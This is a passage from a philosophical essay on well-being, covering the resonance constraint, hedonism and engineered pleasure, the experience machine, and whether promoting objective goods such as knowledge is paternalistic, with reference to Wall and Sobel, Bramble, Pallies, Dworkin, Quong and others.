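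They also say that if a child is going to do something she doesn't love, it is better for her to do something of value, even if she never comes to appreciate it. That last condition is hard to keep in mind because we normally want children to try worthwhile things in the hope that they will come to love them, and our reaction to the example may still depend on that hope.

Wall and Sobel also argue against making resonance a condition on every benefit. They compare it with what they call the Betterness Constraint: if, after suitable deliberation, you value one thing more than another for its own sake, the other can't contribute more to your well-being in itself. Anyone who gives objective goods much weight has to reject this constraint, since otherwise objective goods could only break ties between things you value equally. But it seems just as intuitive that your good should follow your preferences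 as that it should engage you at all. They argue that if we give up the first idea to make room for objective goods, we should be willing to give up the second.

This argument is not conclusive. A fire needs some oxygen to burn, but which of two fires is hotter may depend on the fuel. In the same way, some engagement might be necessary for any benefit even if more engagement doesn't always bring more benefit. Railton's requirement is of this kind, since he asked only for some connection. Telling someone she would benefit more from the music she likes less also seems less alienating than telling her she would benefit from music she can't stand.

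Resonance still matters in several ways on their theory. Some goods, such as friendship, may benefit people only if they enjoy them. People who don't care about an activity tend to do it half-heartedly and get less out of it. Loving something worthwhile also brings an extra benefit. When something has no objective worth, it is good for a person only because she favours it.

Wall and Sobel also hold that a whole life is good for someone only if it is acceptable both subjectively and objectively. Great suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge and achievement, and a completely pointless or debased life can't be good, however pleasant. They are less definite about people who are neither happy nor miserable, and allow that enough objective goods might make up for a lack of enjoyment.

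### The contented person and the doctor

We can now compare what each theory implies about the two lives.

| Theory | The contented person | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional list with pleasure on it | Benefits from all her pleasure, but lacks achievement and knowledge | Benefits from her achievement and knowledge, but lacks pleasure |
| Fletcher's list | Benefits from pleasure and happiness, but lacks achievement | Benefits from her achievement, and perhaps from virtue and self-respect, but lacks pleasure and happiness |
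| Enjoying the good | Benefits only from enjoying worthwhile things | Gains nothing, because she enjoys nothing |
| Robust hybrid | Benefits from enjoying anything that isn't bad, but her life may be too pointless to be good overall | Benefits from her achievement and knowledge, without the bonus for loving them; it is unclear whether her life is good overall |

An unconditional list doesn't escape the alienation objection, since it implies that the doctor benefits from things that don't appeal to her. Fletcher designed his list to avoid the objection, but it has much the same implication for her. He gives up the independent value of knowledge, and in the case of achievement he ensures only that she wanted to succeed. That may be enough if being motivated is a sufficient connection to one's good, but not if a person's good must appeal to her.

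The contented person also raises a difficulty for Fletcher's list. If she achieved something, she would have an aim, so her achievement would involve a favouring attitude. But that is no reason for her to want an achievement now. She is like Ben, the schoolboy who is told that he will want a career by the time he has one. If she would remain uninterested even when fully informed, it is unclear how Fletcher could use his list to explain to her why an achievement would be good for her.

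The robust hybrid theory doesn't escape the objection either, and Wall and Sobel don't claim that it does. They think some alienation is tolerable. They give up the requirement that every benefit engage the person, which lets them say that Ajay benefits from his drink and the doctor from her success. Whether this is a good exchange depends largely on whether we believe the doctor benefits.

Kagan's theory avoids the alienation objection, but it implies that neither unenjoyed achievements nor worthless pleasures benefit people. Denying the value of the pleasures seems both harder to accept and unnecessary. A theory could instead say that all enjoyment benefits people, and that enjoying something worthwhile benefits them more. The contented person would then benefit fully from her pleasure, though she would be better off if she got equal pleasure from mathematics. The doctor would still gain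 nothing. For people who find that too harsh, Kagan suggests that someone's life can be going fairly well even though she herself isn't well off. Woodard observes that it is hard to tell whether our intuitions are about how well the life is going or how well off the person is. In the doctor's case, it would be natural to say that she has done something splendid with her life and got very little out of it.

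## Whether engineered pleasure passes the same test

If knowledge has to engage the contented person to be good for her, pleasure should have to engage her too, so she may not benefit even from her pleasure. Bramble describes how several philosophers have used the alienation objection against hedonism in this way. Anyone who asks how achievement could benefit a person who cares nothing for it can ask the same about pleasure.

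### The ascetic

Fletcher's ascetic avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. Suppose his doctor orders hot baths for a bad back, and he finds them delightful. Hedonists have to say the delight makes his life better, even though he is sorry to have felt it and would have preferred a bath that only eased the pain.

The ascetic probably likes the baths, which weakens the case against hedonism. If pleasure didn't attract him, avoiding it would take no self-discipline. He disapproves of his attraction to the hot water, but that attraction is enough to satisfy Railton's version of the requirement. The baths therefore count against hedonism only if a person has to value what is good for him, as Dorsey's version requires.

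Alexander Sarch raises a similar problem for desire theories. He describes an ascetic who finds the satisfaction of his desires unattractive, though on a desire theory satisfying them is good for him. The natural reply is that he benefits from getting the particular things he desires, which he does find attractive. Van der Deijl thinks hedonists can similarly reply that Fletcher's ascetic benefits from the feeling he has in the bath, which attracts him even if the idea of a life with pleasure in it does not.

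Hedonists would find it harder to explain someone who felt pleasure but was not drawn to the feeling at all. Whether such a person could exist depends on what pleasure is.

### Feeling good and liking a feeling

An experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, according to felt-quality theories, or because the person likes or wants it, according to attitude-based theories. In Heathwood's attitude-based theory, as Bramble states it, a sensation is a pleasure at a given moment if and only if the person wants that very sensation, for its own sake, to be occurring at that moment.

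The main argument for attitude-based theories is that pleasures don't seem to have any feeling in common. The philosopher Fred Feldman contrasts the drowsy warmth of sunbathing on a quiet beach with the cold, invigorating pleasure of drinking beer on a hot day. All they seem to share is that we like them. An argument against these theories is that we seem to like experiences because they are pleasant. Similarly, we hate headaches because they hurt, and it would be odd to say they hurt because we hate them.

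Bramble adds that people are poor observers of their own experience, so they might miss a feeling that all pleasures share. He quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron about someone who lives with a whining refrigerator and after a while stops hearing it. She doesn't notice until the compressor cuts out that she has a headache and that the noise had been making her experience unpleasant all along.

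Another objection to attitude-based theories bears directly on engineered contentment. *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (2025) starts from the idea that an attitude is always about something, whereas a pleasant mood may not be. Defenders can answer that moods have very general or indefinite objects, but the paper argues that this answer doesn't work for blissful states in meditation. A drug might well produce a steady contentment that isn't about anything either. The objection may have less force against Heathwood's version, since a person can want the feeling itself to continue.

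If pleasure involves liking, giving the contented person pleasure means giving her something she likes, so engineered pleasure passes the test by definition. If pleasure is a felt quality, a drug could in principle produce the feeling but leave her indifferent to it, and so fail the test.

Suppose a technician leaves a woman's sensations exactly as they are but makes her want one of them, such as the faint pressure of her chair. On Heathwood's attitude-based theory, she now has pleasure for as long as she sits there. It is hard to believe that this makes her better off if nothing feels any different to her, so hedonists may have less reason to prefer such a theory here than it seems.

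Bramble rejects attitude-based theories for much the same reason. On these theories, a person's pleasure can increase without any change in what her experience is like, which conflicts with the experience requirement, his main reason for being a hedonist. A defender could reply that wanting a sensation changes how it feels, but then all pleasures might share the feeling of being wanted, which would undermine the argument from sunbathing and beer.

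### Whether pleasure can leave someone cold

Hedonists who accept a felt-quality theory have tried to show that pleasure still engages everyone who feels it. Hawkins thinks people involuntarily welcome pleasure, but only while it lasts. This response is more basic than a considered attitude, so the ascetic can welcome the hot water while wishing he didn't.

Van der Deijl argues that pleasures are feelings that feel good, and that any such feeling must attract us as a feeling. He compares pleasure to cake, which still attracts a dieter who has decided not to eat it. Alwood claims only that nobody can be *completely* alienated from his own pleasure. Someone who is trying to avoid pleasure may be substantially alienated from it, and his distress may make the whole experience bad for him, but the pleasant part still does him some good.

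The recent defence of felt-quality hedonism that introduced Bea and her bees agrees that pleasure resonates with people but finds these arguments too contentious. It argues that if the involuntary welcome is a favouring attitude, it may not accompany every possible pleasure. On one interpretation, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't mind it, and someone might similarly feel pleasure without liking it. We might also fail to favour pleasures that are very mild, very intense or very long-lasting, or that come from a source we object to. If the welcome isn't an attitude, it seems to be just a second sensation following the first, and the person may not care for that one either.

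Van der Deijl's argument has a similar problem. Saying that a pleasure "feels good" could mean that the person likes it, which is what he needs to prove. It could also mean that the feeling is in fact valuable, but that would not show whether the person likes it.

Asymbolia is weaker evidence than it may seem. Perhaps people who don't mind their pain still feel where it is and whether it burns or stabs, but have lost the quality that made it feel bad. The corresponding case for pleasure would be a man who can taste chocolate but no longer finds it pleasant, and hedonists don't think the taste benefits him.

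Long-lasting pleasure matters more here, because engineered pleasure is supposed to last. A woman who has felt the same glow for ten years may no longer have any attitude towards it, just as Haybron's refrigerator owner has none towards the noise. If so, a felt-quality hedonist has to say that the glow still benefits her every day, while the usual form of the resonance constraint implies that it no longer does.

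The defence of hedonism avoids this result by requiring less. A good need only have a non-accidental connection with a person's favouring attitudes, or be something she is capable of caring about. The defence finds two such connections for pleasure. People tend to get pleasure from things they already care about, such as music or making art. They also tend to like pleasure itself, which helps to explain why our ancestors ate, slept and had children. Even someone firmly opposed to pleasure would be recognisably the same person if she came to care about it.

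Engineered pleasure clearly has the second connection but may lack the first. A drug could give a musician and a gardener the same pleasure, and keep giving it after they had lost interest in music and gardening. This pleasure still passes the test because one connection is enough, but it seems to suit each of them less closely than the pleasures they get from their own interests.

Objectivists can also use the weaker constraint. If a glow can be good for a woman who has stopped noticing it, because she could easily care about it, then geometry might be good for a woman who could easily care about geometry. Hedonists can still deny that knowledge is good in itself, but they can't use this constraint to argue against it unless she is incapable of caring about knowledge.

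### Hedonism without the constraint

Bramble would rather reject the resonance constraint than weaken it. He imagines Testy Tom, an old man in 1964 who thinks the Beatles are worthless and a bad influence on the young. An injury keeps Tom at home, where his wife insists on playing the band's records, and to his horror he starts tapping his toes and enjoying "Please Please Me".

Disgruntled Dick is a retired colonel who has renounced love as weak and worthless. When his long-lost daughter returns, he feels a little closeness for the first time and sincerely wishes he didn't. Bramble thinks that Tom's enjoyment makes his life better in at least one respect, and that Dick's feelings could be the best things that ever happen to him.

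These cases count strongly against the view that people must approve of whatever benefits them. They don't refute Fanciullo's version, because a man who enjoys a song enough to tap his toes is affectively engaged. Dick's case is also hard to judge because he gets his daughter back as well as the feelings, and we may suspect that he will change his mind. If a nurse instead gave him a drug that produced the same glimmers while he sat alone, and he hated having them for the rest of his life, it would be much less obvious that they were the best things that ever happened to him. A hedonist has to say that they would be just as good for him if they really felt the same, though Bramble doubts that anything except love could give someone the full range of such feelings in the long run.

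Bramble explains why the constraint seems plausible if it is false. Part of his explanation is that there is no point in choosing peppermint ice cream if you dislike it. "Dislike" here just means that it tastes bad to you, so hedonists can explain the example without the constraint. If he is right, the alienation objection to unenjoyed knowledge may be persuasive largely because of the hedonist thought that what brings you no pleasure does you no good.

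Bramble also gives hedonists a reason to think the contented person is missing something. He holds that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to someone's lifetime well-being if it only repeats one she has already had, although it may still relax or sustain her. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, whereas getting to know one friend feels different from getting to know another, and learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle. On this view, an unchanging feeling of contentment is worth little after the first day, and learning matters for the contented person because it could give her new pleasures.

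That may explain why her life looks thin to other people, but the principle is hard to accept. In his final statement of the theory, Bramble treats pain the same way, which seems to imply that a second migraine exactly like the first is not in itself bad for the person who has it. His principle also gives her no reason to prefer learning to a drug that produced a different pleasure each day.

### What the contented person takes pleasure in

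Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, claims that a person's attitude makes something good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in that thing. Taking pleasure in something requires a pleasant experience that represents it. A man who had never heard of solar flares wouldn't be taking pleasure in them, even if they somehow caused him pleasant feelings.

Both the pleasure and the thing she takes pleasure in are good for her, so this isn't hedonism. In one of Pallies's examples, a violinist is excited to play at a party and would love to have everyone's attention, but she is so absorbed in playing that she never finds out whether anyone is listening. Her evening feels the same either way, but Pallies thinks it is better for her if people are listening.

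On this theory, how much the contented person benefits depends on how her drug works. If it produces a pleasant feeling that isn't about anything, she benefits only from the pleasure itself. Pallies is confident that pleasure is good for people, but leaves open whether this is because pleasures are partly directed at themselves or because pleasure is an objective good. If the drug makes her delight in her breakfast, the weather and her neighbour's cat, those things become good for her too. Two women could therefore feel equally good all day, but one who delighted in the things around her would be better off than one whose pleasure wasn't about anything. She would also have an advantage over someone in Nozick's experience machine, because the things she delights in are real.

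The theory is less clear about whether the contented person is missing out on knowledge. If she is uninterested even when informed, her attitudes don't make knowledge good for her, but Pallies allows that knowledge may still be objectively good for her. If she is only uninformed, she would take pleasure in geometry once she understood some, but it is unclear whether that counts as being disposed to take pleasure in it now.

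Another of his characters, Eva, thinks she should walk to work through the park rather than the city. Her parents always told her the park was better, and as a child she accepted this without thinking. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but she gets no pleasure from them. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them.

Pallies's argument depends on Eva's lack of pleasure, not on where her values came from. If her parents had brought her up to love the park, the walks would be good for her. It seems to follow that the walks would also be good for her if her parents had used a drug to make her love it.

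### When the attitude was installed

The procedure that made the altered woman content also removed the interest in knowledge that might have led her to find her pleasure insufficient. Under most versions of the resonance constraint, how an attitude came about doesn't matter, so her engineered liking counts.

Not every installed attitude makes its object good for the person who has it. Pallies describes an addict with an unlimited supply of a drug that he can release into his blood by pressing a button on his wrist. He gets an urge at regular intervals, presses the button, and the urge goes away. He gets no pleasure from the drug or from thinking about it. He hardly seems better off than someone with neither the urge nor the drug. But the altered woman enjoys her life, so this example doesn't show that her contentment is worthless.

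The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives a more demanding test. As Alwood explains, Sumner identifies well-being with *authentic* happiness, and thinks a person's happiness consists in how she experiences the conditions of her life. Her happiness is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. Roughly, it must not depend on ignorance or mistakes about her life, and it must be her own rather than the product of manipulation.

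The altered woman can be informed and still be delighted with her life. She may know exactly what the procedure did and have reread all her old notebooks. Someone in the experience machine would fail the information part of the test, because she falsely believes she has written a great novel.

Whether the altered woman's happiness is autonomous seems to depend on how she came to have the procedure. If she chose it after long reflection, her contentment is plausibly her own, though she no longer holds the values that led her to choose the procedure. If someone drugged her without her knowledge, her contentment didn't begin as her own. She might make it her own by approving of it later, but the drug may have caused that approval too. If later approval were always enough, any manipulation thorough enough to produce it would pass the test. But if it were never enough, a man treated while too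 depressed to consent could never be authentically happy about his recovery.

A defender of engineered contentment can point out that upbringing also gives people attitudes they didn't choose. A child who grows up among musicians may love music all her life, and we still think concerts are good for her even though she never chose to love them. If the altered woman's contentment isn't her own just because other people caused it, then hardly anyone's contentment is their own.

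This shows that an outside cause is not enough to disqualify an attitude. But upbringing usually leaves people able to change their minds. The musicians' daughter may get bored with practising, meet people who care about other things, and give up the violin at fifteen. The altered woman, by contrast, gets little of the feedback that corrected Lonnie.

Some upbringings are just as closed, like that of the orphan who became a monk without ever hearing about other lives. And some drugs wear off by the evening, leaving people free to reconsider. So the important difference is whether an attitude can still change in response to thought and experience, not whether it came from upbringing or engineering.

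A procedure also replaces concerns that an adult already had, while a young child has few settled concerns to replace. This helps explain why we think the altered woman has lost something, but may not think so of a woman whose parents had her genetically altered before birth, even if the two now have the same attitudes. But a past loss doesn't settle what would benefit the altered woman today. People's concerns change dramatically when they have children or find a religion, and we don't usually keep judging what is good for them by what they used to care about.

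Sumner's condition seems too strict if it implies that unchosen pleasures don't benefit people at all. Suppose someone secretly puts a harmless painkiller in a man's tea. He didn't choose the relief and doesn't know where it came from, but he is surely better off. The altered woman's pleasant afternoon seems to benefit her in the same way, whoever arranged it.

The condition is more convincing when we treat the altered woman's contentment as her judgment of her life. If a restaurant secretly hypnotised its customers into writing good reviews, we would learn little from the reviews, even if the customers had enjoyed their meals. Likewise, her contentment can be good for her without being good evidence that she lacks nothing.

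The procedure made her indifferent to knowledge as well as making her like pleasure. Someone who accepts the resonance constraint could say that pleasure is good for her because she likes it, but deny that her indifference prevents knowledge from being good for her. They would then have to explain why the indifference doesn't count, even though no amount of information would remove it. The best explanation is probably that the procedure left her unable to reconsider it, though some people are naturally incurious and just as unlikely to change.

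### What people say about the experience machine

Many people say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine, and philosophers often take this to show that pleasure isn't all that matters to well-being. Bramble lists several explanations that hedonists have offered for this reluctance. People may not fully imagine that the machine will work, they may be thinking about whether entering is morally permissible, or they may have an irrational fear of the technology. They may also be biased towards the life they already have. He cites work by the philosophers Felipe De Brigard and Dan Weijers on such explanations.

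Bramble doesn't think these explanations are enough, because many people can set such worries aside and still feel that entering would not be best for them. He suggests that they are put off mainly by the permanent separation from other people. Many would happily enter a shared machine with their friends, he says, and people commonly say they would enter alone if they had no friends or faced a life in solitary confinement. He presents these as familiar reactions, not as survey results.

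He imagines a machine that would give someone exactly the experiences she would have had outside it, to remove any difference in experience. It seems to him that entering it would make no difference to her well-being, though he accepts that not everyone will agree.

Researchers could test for a bias towards one's present life by reversing Nozick's question, asking people to imagine that they have been in a machine all along and to say whether they would leave. If the same people refused both to enter and to leave, their refusal to enter would be only weak evidence that they care about reality.

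We can't learn much about the contented person from either question. She isn't deceived, so someone who would refuse the machine because its experiences are false might have no objection to her drug. People also answer with the attitudes they have now. A scientist who loves her work may be repelled by the thought of a life without it, but the woman on the drug isn't repelled by her own life. At most, the scientist's answer shows that such a life doesn't attract her while she is deliberating, not whether it would engage her once she was living it. Reversing the question doesn't solve this problem, because imagining that you have spent years in a machine doesn't give you the attitudes those years would have produced.

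People's choices may also not reflect what they think is good for them. A father might stay out of the machine for his children's sake, even if he believed he would be better off inside. Korva, who has moral reasons to give up meat, could make a similar sacrifice. A majority could also be wrong about what is good for them, just as the ascetic may be wrong about his baths.

Asking people who already live on engineered pleasure would not help if, like the altered woman, they had lost whatever would make them miss their old interests. We could learn more from people whose drug had worn off and whose old interests had returned, because they could compare the two lives. But even they might misjudge how much the pleasure was worth, having just lost so much of it.

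## When promoting objective goods becomes paternalistic

Fletcher warned that even if some knowledge would be good for the contented person, it doesn't follow that anyone may make her acquire it. He thinks no theory of well-being settles what we should do about people who don't care for the things on a list of objective goods. A surgeon may know that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it if the patient refuses.

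Theories of well-being differ on how much an interference harms someone. Hooker puts autonomy on his list, so on his theory forcing a woman to study geometry takes one good from her while giving her another. A hedonist has to count how much she would dislike the lessons. But even if she would gain on balance, we would still need to know whether she has a right to make choices that leave her worse off.

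### Interference, substitution and distrust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

- he interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
- he does so without her consent;
- he does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

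Failing to act can also be paternalistic, as when a doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient who has a right to know it. An earlier essay by Dworkin, also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against a person only to protect others. Dworkin contrasts this with General Hershey's view that "a fellow should be compelled to become better".

Dworkin finds the condition about liberty the hardest to apply. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and so leaves that child's share to another child, with instructions to use it in the first child's interests. This seems paternalistic, even though the father doesn't seem to have limited anyone's liberty, since the first child had no legal claim to the money.

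Seana Shiffrin's definition of paternalism covers the father. She says a paternalist substitutes his own judgment or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly hers to control, because he thinks his own is better. He can do this without restricting her liberty or thinking of her welfare. For example, a man who takes over a friend's dinner party because he is the better cook can be paternalistic even if he cares only about the meal.

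Jonathan Quong calls an act paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's life in some respect and is motivated by a negative judgment about her ability to manage that matter well herself, even with the relevant information. Warning a hiker that a bridge is broken isn't paternalistic by this definition, because it doesn't imply that he would choose badly once he knew. Quong thinks that judging an adult incapable in this way denies her equal status. Critics reply that such judgments are sometimes accurate and well supported, and they doubt that acting on a justified belief wrongs someone just because of what the belief is about. A woman who hides her brother's wallet because he gambles whenever he drinks may be wrong to do so, but probably not because she has misjudged him.

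### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

A weak paternalist thinks we may interfere with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their ends. A strong paternalist thinks we may also interfere with ends that are mistaken or irrational. In Dworkin's examples, if a driver really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make him wear a seat belt. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to extra safety, only a strong paternalist may make him wear a helmet.

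A soft paternalist may interfere with a choice to check whether it is informed. Mill described someone about to walk across a damaged bridge. Suppose we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him, whereas a hard paternalist may sometimes stop him.

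These distinctions are easy to confuse because people who lack information often choose poor means to their ends. But the uninformed contented woman has made a different kind of mistake. She doesn't know that she would love geometry, and she has no interest in understanding anything. A week of compulsory lessons would correct her ignorance, but it would give her a new end rather than help her achieve one she already has. So we can't defend the lessons as weak paternalism.

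Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes two kinds of paternalism by the standard used to judge the person mistaken. The paternalism is internal if the standard belongs to her own evaluative point of view, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, and external if it comes from wholly outside that point of view. Interfering with the uninformed woman could be internal, because her own informed self would want geometry for her. Interfering with a woman who stays uninterested even when fully informed would be external. This fits Railton's view of what is good for each of them. It is less clear that internal paternalism is easier to justify. The uninformed woman may not recognise herself in someone who spends her evenings on proofs, and we would still be forcing her to attend a class even if we did it on behalf of her informed self.

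### What might people do about the contented person?

The people around her could do anything from forming an opinion to forcing her into a classroom. The table covers only cases where they act solely for her own good or, in the case of upbringing, for the child's.

| Step | Gerald Dworkin: interference without consent | Shiffrin: substituted judgment | Quong: distrust of her ability |
|---|---|---|---|
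| Judging that she lacks something | No | No | No |
| Telling her so | No, if honest | No, if it only gives her reasons | No, if it only informs her |
| Offering her a trial | No | No | No, if the offer only helps her find out |
| Declining to supply engineered pleasure | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if the supplier doubts her ability to choose |
| Shaping children's tastes | Often | Depends on whether the choice is already the child's | Yes, if the parent doubts the child's ability to choose |
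| Withdrawing the pleasure | Yes, unless she has agreed | Yes, unless she has agreed | Yes, if they doubt her ability to choose |
| Compelling activity | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they doubt her ability to choose |

Merely judging that a person's life lacks an objective good isn't paternalistic, because the judgment doesn't do anything to her. It also doesn't have to mean that she chooses badly, since every life leaves out something worth having.

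A friend who tells her what he thinks, gives his reasons and then drops the subject leaves the decision with her. If he raises it every day to wear her down, he is no longer relying on his reasons, and both Shiffrin and Quong could object. Lying to her is also paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition. Dworkin distinguishes lies about how to reach one's goals from lies that affect one's thinking about which goals to have. The friend misleads her about a risk if he falsely says that the drug damages the liver, but he interferes with her thinking about how to live if he falsely says that everyone who lives as she does ends in despair.

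Offering her a weekend course is harmless if she can simply say no. But suppose the local council enrols everyone who takes the drug in a course and lets them opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Critics complain that many nudges work on people without their knowledge. The council could avoid this by announcing what it was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default kept its effect even after people learned why it was there.

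A more basic objection remains even if the council is open about what it is doing. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as a way of helping people towards ends they already have. Automatic enrolment in a pension is easy to defend this way because most employees want an income when they are old. This defence doesn't cover the council's course, because the contented person doesn't want what the course provides and the council is relying on her inertia to get her into it.

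The definitions of paternalism differ most over refusing to supply the pleasure. A pharmacist who won't sell her the drug takes nothing she had a right to, but if he refuses because he thinks she should be doing something better with her life, he substitutes his judgment for hers. If he refuses because he doesn't want to spend his own life selling bliss, he isn't being paternalistic under any of the definitions, even though she still goes without the drug. A legal ban goes further because it also stops every willing supplier. Dworkin would call this impure paternalism, since the law restricts sellers to protect buyers who accept the risk.

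The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Mill thought people who interfere with an adult of sound mind must justify doing so, whereas with a child, other things being equal, those who object to the interference must justify their objection. Sládeček applies Quong's definition to a parent whose child refuses healthy food. The parent might use force, offer rewards, or stop keeping junk food in the house. All three can be paternalistic if the parent acts on the belief that the child can't yet decide well, but that belief is usually true. Influencing tastes that have barely formed is different because there may be no settled preference to override. Parents can't avoid the issue by doing nothing, since children will pick up some tastes from them anyway.

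Withdrawing the drug from an adult is an interference. A soft paternalist could still defend a short withdrawal if someone had drugged her without her knowledge, just as he could defend stopping the man at the bridge to warn him. But the man has the same desires before and after the warning, whereas the altered woman might want to keep the drug while she is taking it and want never to take it again once it has worn off. A pause would then show that her wishes conflict, but not which one we should follow. Her agreement in advance would help. If she told her sister before starting that she wanted to stop after a year and think again, her sister wouldn't simply be overruling her by withdrawing the drug then, even if she protested.

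Compelling her to study is the most intrusive step and, for some goods, the least likely to succeed. A teacher could probably make her learn some geometry. But nobody can be forced into friendship, and she can achieve something only if she aims at it herself. If her only aim is to finish the lessons, she could achieve that.

### Goods that people do not endorse

Some political philosophers have argued that forcing goods on people is pointless as well as wrong. Ronald Dworkin, who is not the Dworkin of the definition above, held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it, a claim philosophers call the endorsement constraint. He rejected the idea that endorsement only adds to value a thing would have had anyway. Will Kymlicka also argued that people have to lead their lives "from the inside", by their own beliefs about what is valuable. On this view, forcing a man to kneel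 in church doesn't improve his life if he thinks prayer is worthless.

The endorsement constraint resembles the resonance constraint, but endorsing something means judging it valuable, whereas resonance, on most versions, can consist in liking or enjoying it. Testy Tom enjoys the Beatles without endorsing them, and Hannah endorses her new house without feeling anything about it. So an argument for one constraint may not support the other.

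T. M. Wilkinson rejected the endorsement constraint in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), and the constraint seems to need more support than the usual examples provide. Kymlicka's example of prayer is persuasive because sincere prayer involves believing that prayer is worthwhile, so someone who merely kneels and mouths the words isn't praying at all. But a bored student who thinks geometry is pointless can still understand a proof. The prayer example therefore can't show that his understanding does him no good.

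The constraint is also a limited objection to paternalism, because many paternalistic laws protect things that people already endorse. A motorcyclist who resents his helmet presumably endorses being able to walk and talk, which the helmet may preserve. The constraint might also allow officials to make someone learn to read for the sake of a job she wants, even if she sees no value in reading itself. In both cases, the person's life improves because she has something she endorses, whether or not she endorses the law.

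The constraint matters most for the contented person if she has thought about knowledge and finds no value in it. If the constraint is true, making her study can't in itself improve her life while she holds that view. But this is a claim about whether the lessons would benefit her, so someone who opposes them only for this reason would have to drop the objection if they turned out to benefit her.

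### When approval comes later

People often come to approve of things that others once made them do. Ronald Dworkin discussed a child whose parents force him to practise music. He will probably agree later that it made his life better, and if he doesn't, he has lost little. The endorsement constraint doesn't rule out this kind of pressure, provided that the endorsement can come later.

A government could try to use the same argument to justify forcing the contented woman to study for a year, expecting her to be grateful by the end. Dworkin resisted this by limiting which endorsements count. If the method that secures someone's approval also damages her ability to think about whether the change is good, her approval doesn't show that her life has improved. He thought the threat of criminal punishment tends to have this effect.

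So it matters how the approval came about. If the woman approves because she now understands some geometry and finds it beautiful, she is responding to geometry. But if she approves because she has spent a year with people who punished every complaint, she may only have come to accept something she couldn't escape. It isn't always easy to tell these apart from outside, but her later behavior can help. Continuing to do geometry when nobody is checking is better evidence that she values it than thanking her teachers on the last day of class.

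Suppose that, if nobody had made her study, she would have been just as glad about that. Then her gratitude for the lessons doesn't show that they were better for her than her old life. And if later approval were enough to justify the lessons, it would also justify the procedure that made the altered woman content.

Even if a person benefits from something imposed on them and sincerely endorses it, that doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to impose it. If a thief steals a man's ticket, the man might miss his train and meet his future wife on the platform. He may be glad for the rest of his life that it happened, but the thief still had no right to take the ticket.

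### Perfectionists who are wary of force

Perfectionists think some ways of living are better than others whatever people want, but several of the best-known perfectionists are cautious about coercion. Joseph Raz thinks the state should help to provide valuable options and discourage worthless ones, because autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good. But he thinks criminal penalties are too indiscriminate for this purpose, because imprisoning someone for living badly also prevents him from living well. He would rather the state used subsidies, taxes and publicity.

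Thomas Hurka gives another reason for restraint. A person's excellence depends heavily on how she thinks and chooses, so other people can do more to provide the conditions for it than to produce it. He also counts autonomous choice as a form of excellence. On this view, a law that forces the contented woman into a library may achieve very little, even by perfectionist standards.

Pauer-Studer (2001), in *Liberalism, Perfectionism, and Civic Virtue*, argues that a moderate political perfectionism is compatible with liberal values. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, likewise defends a moderate version of the view that the state should promote the good life. Quong, however, thinks that even subsidies tend to be paternalistic. If people can judge for themselves whether a concert is worth the price, why should the state make it cheaper? One answer is that some residents can't afford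 it. A city can subsidise concerts for that reason without supposing that those residents are bad at choosing how to spend an evening.

The difficult question for a perfectionist may be about desires rather than behaviour. *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2017), by Richard Arneson, opens with Heathcliff and Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for each other wreaks havoc on several lives, including their own. Long after Catherine's death, Heathcliff's life still revolves around her. He doesn't seem half-hearted about his love or alienated from it. Anyone who wishes, for his sake, that he had loved differently is judging the desire itself and not just how he pursued it.

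On a simple desire theory, the trouble with his desire is that he can't satisfy it. This seems to imply that a mother who could choose her child's desires should choose strong ones that are easy to satisfy, such as a passion for counting grass. Most people would think she had let the child down. A desire theorist can reply that such a narrow passion is risky, since circumstances change and the child may need other interests. That is sensible for ordinary children, but less helpful if the alternative is engineered pleasure, which by stipulation is safe and doesn't wear off. An objectivist can say more simply that the mother should help her child to want things that are worth wanting.

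The alienation objection doesn't count against widening a child's interests, since more things can then benefit the child. By the same reasoning, a perfectionist who accepts the resonance constraint has less reason to make bored adults visit museums and more reason to influence what they like. Some people will find that influence more worrying than forced visits, because adults who are forced to go at least know that someone is making them.

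### Interference without objective goods

The case for objective goods is separate from the case for imposing them, and people can hold any combination of views about the two. Arneson (1998), in his encyclopedia entry *Paternalism*, describes two common arguments against paternalism. The first is practical: allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or at least less good than strictly refusing it. The second is that paternalism violates people's right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Neither argument requires denying that knowledge is good for people who don't want it, so an objectivist can believe that the grass counter is wasting his life and still defend his right to keep counting.

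People who deny that there are any objective goods can still favour a lot of interference. Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012), mainly because people are predictably bad at choosing means to their own ends. A smoker may want a long life more than he wants cigarettes but keep smoking anyway. A ban could help him get what he wants most, so Conly can justify it without a list of things that are good for him whatever he wants.

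Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, and that any net benefit justifies interference, would even have a reason to put the contented woman's drug in the ascetic's tea. She would be imposing engineered pleasure on him for his own good, not knowledge. If we object to this, it can't be only because we think pleasure is bad for him. Part of the objection is presumably that he should decide what goes in his tea.

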